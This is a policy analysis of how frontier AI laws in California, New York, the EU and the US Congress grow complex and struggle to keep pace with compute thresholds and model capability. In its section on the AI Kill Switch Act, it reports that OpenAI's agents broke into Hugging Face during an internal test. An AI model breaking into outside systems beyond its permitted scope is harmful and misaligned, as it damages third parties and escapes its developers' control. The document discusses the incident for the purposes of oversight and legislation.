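New Zealand's statutes grew from 2.5 million words in 1908 to more than 23 million by 2023, according to Gill, Shipman and Simpson (2025). Two of the three work for the Parliamentary Counsel Office, which publishes the country's legislation and supplied the data. The number of Acts levelled off before the 1980s, so most of the later growth came from longer Acts. The word count kept rising through the deregulation of the 1980s and early 1990s, and grew at similar rates under both main parties.

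US federal regulations contained 103.2 million words in January 2020, according to Moffa's *Word Limited* (2020), which takes the count from QuantGov, an open-source platform for analysing regulatory text. Moffa also used figures from the Office of the Federal Register to calculate that the typical length of a new rule rose from about two pages in the 1970s to nearly ten by the time of his study. Agencies issued fewer rules each year over that period.

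European legislation has followed the same trend. Hinterleitner and colleagues report that the average Commission proposal grew from about 1,000 words in the early 1990s to more than 4,000 in 2021, and that EU laws also contain more cross-references than they used to.

*Testing theories of policy growth* (2024) counted policies instead of words, using environmental laws in 21 OECD countries from 1976 to 2020. Each policy combined a target, such as carbon dioxide emissions from factories, with an instrument, such as an emission standard or a tax. If a country with a standard for those emissions also began taxing them, its count rose by one. The average country had 40 policies in 1976 and 115 in 2020. Hinterleitner and colleagues describe the growth over this period as fivefold, but by these averages it was just under threefold.

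The study then tested four factors that might explain the growth. Each percentage below shows how much more likely a government was to add a policy when the factor was fairly strong than when it was fairly weak.

| Explanation | How the study measured it | Effect on the chance of a new policy |
|---|---|---|
| Organised interests have close ties to government | An index of how far governments negotiate with national associations | About 80% higher |
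| The public demands action | Mentions of the environment in party manifestos | About 20% higher |
| Close elections make politicians pass more laws | The governing parties' risk of losing power | No significant effect |
| Divided power forces politicians to compromise | The number of institutions that can block a policy, and how far they disagree | No significant effect overall |

Where more institutions could block a policy, "soft" instruments such as subsidies and voluntary schemes were about 70% more likely, but binding standards, bans and taxes were not. The study suggests that those who can block a bill mostly add provisions that benefit them or leave them free to choose.

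These results apply only loosely to frontier AI. The strongest explanation concerns countries where governments bargain regularly with a few large associations, and the United States mostly doesn't work that way. The drafting of the EU Code, with its working groups of companies, rightsholders and civil society, was closer to this model. The study also measured how many policies a country had, not how complicated they were.

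### How complexity builds up

Compromise is one source of complexity. Hinterleitner and colleagues describe the political scientist Steven Teles's argument that the points where someone can block a bill work like toll booths. Whoever controls one demands something in return for letting the bill through, often an exception or an extra provision. The two exceptions to external evaluation in the EU Code may have arisen this way, since they suited the developers whose signatures the Code needed.

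Bargaining can also add institutions. SB 1047 began with a single Frontier Model Division to oversee developers. In the version that passed, the Government Operations Agency would write the rules and a nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have to approve them. The governor, the speaker of the Assembly and a Senate committee would choose the board's members, who had to include people from the AI industry and the open-source community.

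Legislators create tiers to spare smaller companies. In SB 53, the California Legislature said it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Every frontier developer must therefore publish seven basic items about a new model, and large ones must add four summaries about risk. A revenue test needs supporting rules. Suppose a developer earns $450 million a year and its parent company's other business earns $100 million. SB 53 adds the two together, which makes the developer a large one. This requires the law to define "affiliate" and the developer to check the whole group's accounts.

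Statutes also leave details to later documents. The sociologist Max Weber observed that rules lead to more rules, and the US health reform of 2010 is an extreme example. According to Hinterleitner and colleagues, the law was 906 pages long, and officials then added about 10,000 pages of regulations specifying how it would work. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports New York Governor Hochul's complaint that the original RAISE Act imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Yet the amended law gives the Department of Financial Services broad power to write regulations, so a developer cannot learn all its future duties from the statute. Several later documents already add detail to Article 55 of the EU AI Act.

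Incidents lead to new duties, which may remain after the emergency has passed. *Testing theories of policy growth* cites research by Robert Higgs on the Great Depression, the two world wars and the Cold War, each of which left the US government with lasting new programmes. After the Hugging Face attack, the six companies that signed the White House accord promised to prevent their models from unintentionally hacking other systems. This is the clearest example so far in frontier AI, but the promise is voluntary. Most of the binding duties that politicians discussed in response to the attack, such as Britain's planned rules on reporting AI incidents, were still proposals in early December 2026. The evidence that incidents explain existing frontier laws is therefore weaker than the evidence for tiers or delegation.

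Rules also grow more complex when several governments act at once. In the study of environmental policy, EU members were about 170% more likely than non-members to add a policy, which suggests that another level of government can add many rules. Even a single state can have more than one enforcer. According to the law firm Davis Polk, both the new office and the attorney general can enforce parts of the RAISE Act. California's legislators tried to avoid overlapping local rules by having SB 53 override any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

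Finally, old rules are hard to remove. The political scientist Eugene Bardach wrote in 1976 that ending a policy is "not often attempted and it rarely succeeds", and Hinterleitner and colleagues explain that groups that benefit from a policy organise to defend it. They also cite experiments in which people tended to solve problems by adding something, even when removing something would have worked better. The Senate's 99–1 vote against the moratorium on state AI laws shows how strong the resistance can be, although the moratorium would have suspended those laws, not repealed them. Removal is still possible, and Colorado has replaced its 2024 AI Act with a lighter law.

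### When texts became shorter or more alike

SB 53 is shorter than SB 1047 mainly because legislators left out whole duties, such as mandatory audits and the shutdown requirement. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor". These duties were probably easier to cut because SB 1047 had never taken effect, so no auditor's business or state employee's job depended on it.

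New York's legislators also replaced their own text before it took effect. One finding in the amended version from the New York State Senate repeats a sentence from California's SB 53 almost word for word. The California sentence says the legislature wants more transparency, "but collective safety will depend in part on" developers taking due care, and New York's version changes "but" to "and". MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the copying was not complete.

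These two cases show a limit of the toll-booth theory, which predicts that people who can block a bill will make it more complicated. Newsom and Hochul could both block a bill, but the main result in each state was fewer duties. Whether the power to block a bill adds complexity probably depends on what the person holding it wants. A governor who thinks a bill is too burdensome may demand deletions, while a legislator who wants to protect universities may ask for an exception. This fits the finding that divided power did not increase the number of binding environmental policies.

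New York copied California, which left developers with fewer different definitions to learn, but its new office still added another overlapping regime.

The FRONTIER Act was one part of a 269-page draft. Splitting a text into several bills does not reduce the total number of rules, though it makes the Act look like a simplification. The part on frontier safety also became more complicated in the process, gaining a second kind of outside check and a procedure for emergency orders.

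The EU's Digital Omnibus, which was meant to simplify the AI Act, added six articles and an annex. Unlike legislators in California and New York, the EU's negotiators were changing a law already in force, with its own supervisors, deadlines and planned standards. Companies had begun to prepare for these rules, and civil society groups were defending them. The comparison suggests a rule is easiest to simplify before it takes effect, though four cases are too few to establish this firmly.

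### When complexity is useful

A clause that makes a law longer can also make it less work to follow. For example, SB 53 has a clause that lets a developer include its transparency report in a longer document, such as the "system card" that many developers already publish with a new model. Without this clause, a developer might have to publish the same facts twice.

Precision also makes a rule easier to enforce. SB 1047 would have required developers to write their safety plans in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether they had followed them. A plan to "test regularly for dangerous capabilities" would probably have failed this requirement. A longer plan to run three named tests every month could have passed, because an auditor could check whether the developer ran them.

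Moffa found that longer Environmental Protection Agency rules tended to have higher net benefits, which is some evidence that longer rules can be better. He did not find support for the idea that longer rules are more likely to survive in court. The net benefits are the agency's own estimates, and they may be higher simply because larger problems need longer rules. Still, the finding weakens the claim that long regulations are necessarily wasteful.

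Estimates of the total effect of regulation vary widely, and the two US estimates that Gill and colleagues cite are not about AI. One suggests that the benefits of major new rules are typically four to eight times their costs. The other puts the total cost of regulation at 12% of the economy, though critics have questioned its methods and its lack of attention to benefits. Gill and colleagues add that a longer law may be clearer and cheaper to follow, so their word counts do not measure the burden on companies.

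Proportionality is another good reason for complexity. A single rule for every frontier developer would be simpler than California's two tiers, but it would either impose the full set of duties on a company with little revenue or excuse the largest companies from some of them. The extra tier is fairly simple to apply, because most developers can easily tell whether their revenue is near $500 million.

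### When complexity is costly

Conflicting definitions are harder to justify. SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" differently in its chapters on reporting and on whistleblowers. Suppose criminals steal a model's weights and use them to take $2 million from bank accounts, without injuring anyone. This is a critical safety incident under the whistleblower rules, which include damage to property, but not under the reporting rules, which count theft of weights only if it leads to death or injury. The developer would not have to report the theft under SB 53, although staff who manage the risk of such thefts have whistleblower protection. The legislature may have wanted the protection to be broader than the duty to report, but using the same term for both makes mistakes more likely.

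When California's Department of Technology recommends new definitions, SB 53 does at least require it to consider how complicated it is to determine who is covered, and to aim for simpler tests where possible.

Duplicate requirements add work without adding much safety. For example, New York and Illinois require separate statements of owners and contacts, which a single shared form could replace.

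Complexity can also favour the largest companies. Gill and colleagues cite research finding that the cumulative burden of regulation falls most heavily on small businesses and disadvantaged people. The frontier laws protect the smallest developers through revenue tests, but not those just above the revenue threshold. If compliance cost a hypothetical $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for a developer earning $500 million and 0.05% for one earning $10 billion. The real costs are not yet clear because most of these laws are new.

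More rules also strain regulators. In the 21 OECD countries, environmental policies multiplied while government agencies' capacity to carry them out stayed roughly constant, according to Hinterleitner and colleagues. They cite Limberg and colleagues (2021), who found that new environmental policies improved the environment only where this capacity kept up. The EU's AI Office has about 40 people working on AI safety, who have to supervise developers under the Act, the Code and a growing set of guidance. Overstretched agencies tend to focus on the rules that are easiest to check. For frontier AI, that could mean checking whether a company published its safety framework on time instead of whether its safeguards work.

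## Why the rules are hard to update as capability changes

Governments take years to agree on a rule and put it into force, while developers release better models every few months. Revising a rule also reopens the negotiation behind it, which gives every party another chance to ask for concessions.

### What changed while the EU's rules took effect

The EU's negotiators agreed on the duties for general-purpose models in December 2023. Developers had to comply from 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The Commission began enforcement a year later, according to its announcement *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, so it could not fine a developer until 32 months after the deal. Some of this delay was useful, because developers needed time to prepare and the Code of Practice did not yet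 exist.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to the model. Models tend to succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A result of one hour means the model would complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

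METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released nine months before the EU deal. In May 2026, three months before fines became possible, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours, or about 270 times as long.

The measure has problems, but they are far too small to explain a 270-fold increase. A model with a 16-hour result still fails half of the tasks of that length, and METR's tasks have clearer goals than most jobs. METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In March 2026 it corrected its method, which lowered recent models' results by up to 20%.

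Article 55 requires developers to use state-of-the-art evaluations, a duty that applies to Mythos Preview as well as it did to GPT-4, so the increase does not prove that the EU's rules were out of date when enforcement began. The more detailed texts are at greater risk of becoming outdated. The chairs finished the Code of Practice in July 2025, a month before OpenAI released GPT-5, for which METR's result was about three and a half hours. In guidance written before enforcement began, the European Commission described its regulatory thinking on AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, as "only preliminary".

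### Why a compute threshold ages

A fixed threshold of training computation covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier, and it can miss capable models that needed less computation.

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with 2.1 × 10^25 operations, about twice the EU's threshold. It estimates that xAI trained Grok-3, released in February 2025, with 4.6 × 10^26, or 46 times the threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) assumes in its main scenario that the largest training runs keep growing 4.6-fold each year. At that rate, if a threshold were set at the size of the largest run, the largest run would be ten times the threshold about 18 months later.

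The table gives Epoch's counts and two forecasts. The forecast for 10^25 operations comes from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, and the one for 10^26 comes from Epoch.

| Threshold | Models identified by mid-2025 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations (EU) | 33, and possibly 22 more | 103 to 306 by the end of 2028 |
| 10^26 operations (US state laws) | 2, one of them a speculative estimate | About 30 by the start of 2027, and over 200 by the start of 2030 |

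Today's numbers are certainly higher than those in the middle column, because Epoch's list predates most current frontier models. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold in the coming months. For 10^26 operations, Epoch's forecast of about 30 models is the best available guide, but its more extreme scenarios range from 10 to 80. The forecast also leaves out fine-tuned versions of existing models and any models that developers keep secret.

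Outsiders often cannot tell whether a model is above a threshold. When a developer does not publish enough information, Epoch estimates the training computation from the model's test scores, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, Epoch estimated that Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 1.5 × 10^25 operations to train, which is above the EU's threshold, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it.

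Thresholds also miss some models, partly because training becomes more efficient. Suppose better methods each year halve the computation needed to reach a given capability. A model that took 1.6 × 10^26 operations in 2026 would take 8 × 10^25 in 2027. A new company could then build an equally capable model without becoming a frontier developer under the laws of California, New York or Illinois.

Distillation has a similar effect. A developer uses a large model's answers to train a smaller one, which can then do much of what the large model does, though its own training may use far less computation than the threshold. The FRONTIER Act's definition, like SB 53's, does not mention the computation that another model used to produce the training data.

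Developers also improve models after the main training run, for instance by rewarding them for solving problems correctly. US laws count the computation used in this post-training toward a model's training total, but not the computation that reasoning models such as o1 use to answer questions. A customer can therefore get more capability from the same model by paying for it to work longer, while its training total stays the same.

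*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* argued in early 2025 that gains from making the main training run larger were shrinking, partly because developers were running short of good text, though it acknowledged that other researchers disagreed. The supply of chips also limits the size of the run. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an Epoch researcher estimates that a run of 10^27 operations would need at least 200,000 advanced chips, at a time when OpenAI had about 500,000 and needed many of them to serve customers and run experiments. If developers devote more of their computing power to these other uses, the size of the main run will be a weaker indicator of what a model can do.

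The EU can designate a capable model below the threshold, so in theory it can catch models that the threshold misses. But *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* predicts that the threshold will matter more in practice than the word "presumed" suggests, because a short-staffed AI Office will use it to decide where to look first.

### A bill that may miss the incident behind it

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

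The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require certain companies to be able to stop a model, cut off its users and shut it down. The companies would have to report a "covered incident" to the Secretary of Homeland Security within 15 days. The Secretary could then order a shutdown or a milder response, and a company that disobeyed could face fines of up to $20 million a day.

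The bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face attack, for two reasons:

- An incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack began in a structured test.
- A company must offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The attack involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

Fox News' *AI kill switch bill could shut down rogue models* concludes that the attack probably would not have triggered the emergency power. A government lawyer could argue that the bill's exclusion for red-teaming does not apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and agents inside another company's network are no longer in one. But the bill also excludes "other structured testing", which it does not define.

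The exclusion for testing has a sensible purpose: companies might test less if every bad behaviour their testers deliberately provoked led to a report and a possible shutdown. A narrower exclusion could cover only incidents that stay inside the test environment. The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act excludes tests only from its clause on deceptive models, so a loss of control during a test would still count.

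The Kill Switch bill requires the Secretary to update the definitions of covered companies and covered systems every year, so the Secretary could drop the requirement that a company offer the system to others. But the Secretary has no such power over the definition of an incident, so Congress would have to pass another law to remove its exclusion for testing.

The published text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, so the sponsors probably wrote these definitions without knowing about the attack. They then introduced the bill in response to the attack, even though the bill did not clearly cover it. In late November the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the new members arrived in January.

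### Who can reopen the bargain

Legislators can choose from several ways to keep a rule current. The table compares seven of them.

| Tool | Who can make a change | How fast | What may go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Normally three to six months after the Commission adopts it | The Commission may never propose a change |
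| SB 53's annual recommendations | The California Legislature, on the Department of Technology's advice | About a year after the advice | Legislators may ignore the advice or weaken other parts of the law |
| FRONTIER Act's threshold power | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | At least 180 days after publication of the final rule | The thresholds can only go up |
| Expiry date | The legislature | By a date fixed in advance | Opponents can let a useful rule lapse |
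| Principles made specific later | The regulator | As soon as it can write guidance | Developers may not know what the principle requires |
| Regulating companies instead of models | The legislature, but it may need to act less often | The law covers a company's new methods at once | The law may miss a small company with a dangerous model |
| Licensed private auditors | The auditors, under government supervision | By the next assessment | Developers may choose a lenient auditor |

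The EU's procedure for changing the 10^25 threshold is fairly quick once the Commission decides on a change. The Commission must first consult experts from the member states, according to *Chapter XI* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend that by another three, according to the text published by Mishcon de Reya. If the Commission sent them a new threshold on 1 March 2027, it could take effect in June, or in September after an extension.

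However, Article 51 requires the Commission to act only "when necessary" and sets no date for a review. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one. The threshold was still 10^25 in the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July.

Changing the threshold would also help some developers and hurt others. If it were raised to 10^26 operations, the presumption would no longer apply to GPT-4 or, on Epoch's estimates, to Mistral Large 2, which a European company trained with about 2.1 × 10^25. Other developers would then ask for the same relief. Either Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power to change the threshold at any time, so the Commission has a reason to avoid changes that one of them would strongly dislike.

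California gave its officials less freedom to update the rules. Before SB 53 passed, legislators replaced the attorney general's power to change the bill's scope with annual recommendations to the Legislature, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* still describes this arrangement as somewhat flexible.

The Department of Technology's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, according to the California Legislature. SB 53 took a year from introduction to taking effect, so a bill on the same timetable would change the definitions in January 2028. A reasonable argument for this slower method is that an attorney general who both decides whom the law covers and sues those who break it has a lot of power, while legislators have to vote in public.

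The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending without a vote in Congress. The Under Secretary would have to review them at least every two years and publish the reasons for each decision. A change would need notice and comment and would apply only to duties that arose after it took effect.

The bill requires the Under Secretary to consider advances in algorithms and hardware. These advances are partly reasons to lower the threshold, because they let a developer build a dangerous model with less computation, but the bill allows only increases. If a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could help terrorists make a biological weapon, the Under Secretary could not bring its developer under the Act. States might be unable to regulate that developer either, because the bill as introduced bars new state duties for developers on the same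 subjects. Trahan's proposed floor would remove this limit on states, but it would not necessarily let the Under Secretary lower the threshold.

An expiry date guarantees legislators will return to a subject, but its effect depends on what expires. If a reporting duty ends after three years, its supporters have to win another vote to keep it, and in the US Senate 41 opponents could normally block a renewal. If a ban on state laws ends after three years, as in the June draft of the Great American AI Act, the industry has to win the renewal vote instead. Three years is also a long time for this technology, as long as the time between GPT-4's release and METR's evaluation of Mythos Preview.

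### Principles, companies and auditors

Legislators can also write rules that need fewer updates. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with broad principles for most duties and making them more specific as regulators learn.

Specific rules are easier to enforce and give developers more certainty, but they go out of date and can encourage companies to follow the wording of a rule without serving its purpose. Principles adapt better but cost more to enforce. Schuett and colleagues want regulators and outside experts to oversee developers closely rather than leave them alone with a vague principle, and they call for governments to build up their own expertise urgently.

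Their advice depends on several assumptions, and they accept that stricter rules might be better if these are wrong. They assume that risks change quickly, that safety methods are immature, and that developers are best placed to improve those methods but lack the right incentives. They also assume that regulators have limited expertise but can still judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. This last assumption is the most doubtful, because an official who does not know which tests to require may also struggle to recognise a bad set of tests. Principles still let the official compare different developers' methods before writing detailed rules.

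The EU has followed roughly this path, from Article 55 to the Code and then to the report on Measure 8.1. The Code came 19 months after the political deal, so making a principle specific can take nearly as long as passing a short law.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate companies by their research spending would solve several of the problems with a compute threshold. A company that moved half its budget from large training runs to post-training would still be covered, and nobody would have to decide how to count distillation. But spending limits also become outdated. As training becomes cheaper, a company can build a dangerous model for less money, and a new developer may have one before its spending reaches the limit. The FRONTIER Act uses spending only to sort companies that its compute threshold already covers.

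Licensed private auditors could change their tests without waiting for a new law. The FRONTIER Act would require licence applicants to explain how their methods will keep pace with new technology, and the Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence if the methods became obsolete. METR's trouble with results above 16 hours suggests that methods could become obsolete quickly, since even a specialist tester can run out of suitable tasks.

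Keeping auditors independent is a harder problem. Fiefia told a conference covered by Keith that Utah legislators are considering mandatory audits but worry about companies choosing and paying their own auditors. Schruers said at the same event that legislators first need to define what an audit would measure, and suggested using established standards bodies. That would make audits more consistent, but standards bodies can be slow. The FRONTIER Act would require Congress's audit office to report each year on whether verification organisations were independent of the industry, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

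### The case for stable rules

Developers plan large training runs months in advance, so they need to know which duties will apply when a run ends. Frequent changes would also be hard on smaller companies, which have fewer lawyers to track them. The FRONTIER Act's delay of at least 180 days is a sensible protection for both groups.

Leaving rules unchanged can also protect the weaker side in a negotiation. Small civil society groups struggled to follow one round of drafting for the EU Code, and annual rounds would favor companies with permanent lobbyists. Updates can weaken rules. The Digital Omnibus delayed the EU's high-risk duties, and Anthropic dropped its general pledge to pause when it revised its own framework. A safety group might therefore prefer to keep an outdated threshold if reopening the law would put its audit requirement at risk.

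The argument for adaptive rules is strongest for numbers and test methods, because a threshold can become wrong even if everyone's views stay the same. It is weaker for basic duties, since a duty to report a loss of control should not need rewriting just because models have become better at mathematics. Legislators could keep such duties stable while letting a regulator move thresholds in either direction, with notice and published reasons. Of the tools in the table, the EU's delegated acts come closest to this, but they lack a regular date on which the Commission must decide.

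### Whether regulators have the staff

All of these tools except an expiry date need officials or auditors who understand the models. If the EU's AI Office still had only about 40 people working on AI safety at the end of 2028, the forecast of 103 to 306 models above 10^25 operations would mean roughly three to eight models per person. The workload would be lighter than that because some developers have several similar models, but the same people also have to keep the guidance up to date.

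Britain has the opposite problem, because its AI Security Institute has the experts but no power to make or change rules.

In the United States, the FRONTIER Act would give its new Under Secretary 180 days to issue three sets of regulations, on safety frameworks, the licensing of verification organisations, and which changes to a model or framework trigger new duties. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, notes that the bill creates this post in a single line of its definitions. The June draft would have given CAISI, the existing testing centre, $100 million a year for three years and let it pay technical experts above the normal civil service scale, but the July bill contains neither provision. The commentary adds that CAISI had recently lost two prominent figures, Chris Fall and Paul Christiano.

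The commentary predicts an "unprepared, underpowered office". This is one person's forecast, and the sponsors could still amend the bill, but the official summary also lists no section on funding. At the December conference, Butler also questioned whether existing federal agencies had enough expertise and coordination to oversee AI, and suggested a more unified structure.

A shortage of experts would make some regulatory tools harder to update than others. A small office could raise a compute threshold every two years using public estimates like Epoch's. It would need far more skill to decide that a private auditor's tests for biological weapons had become obsolete, especially if the auditor and the developer both insisted that the tests were still good enough.
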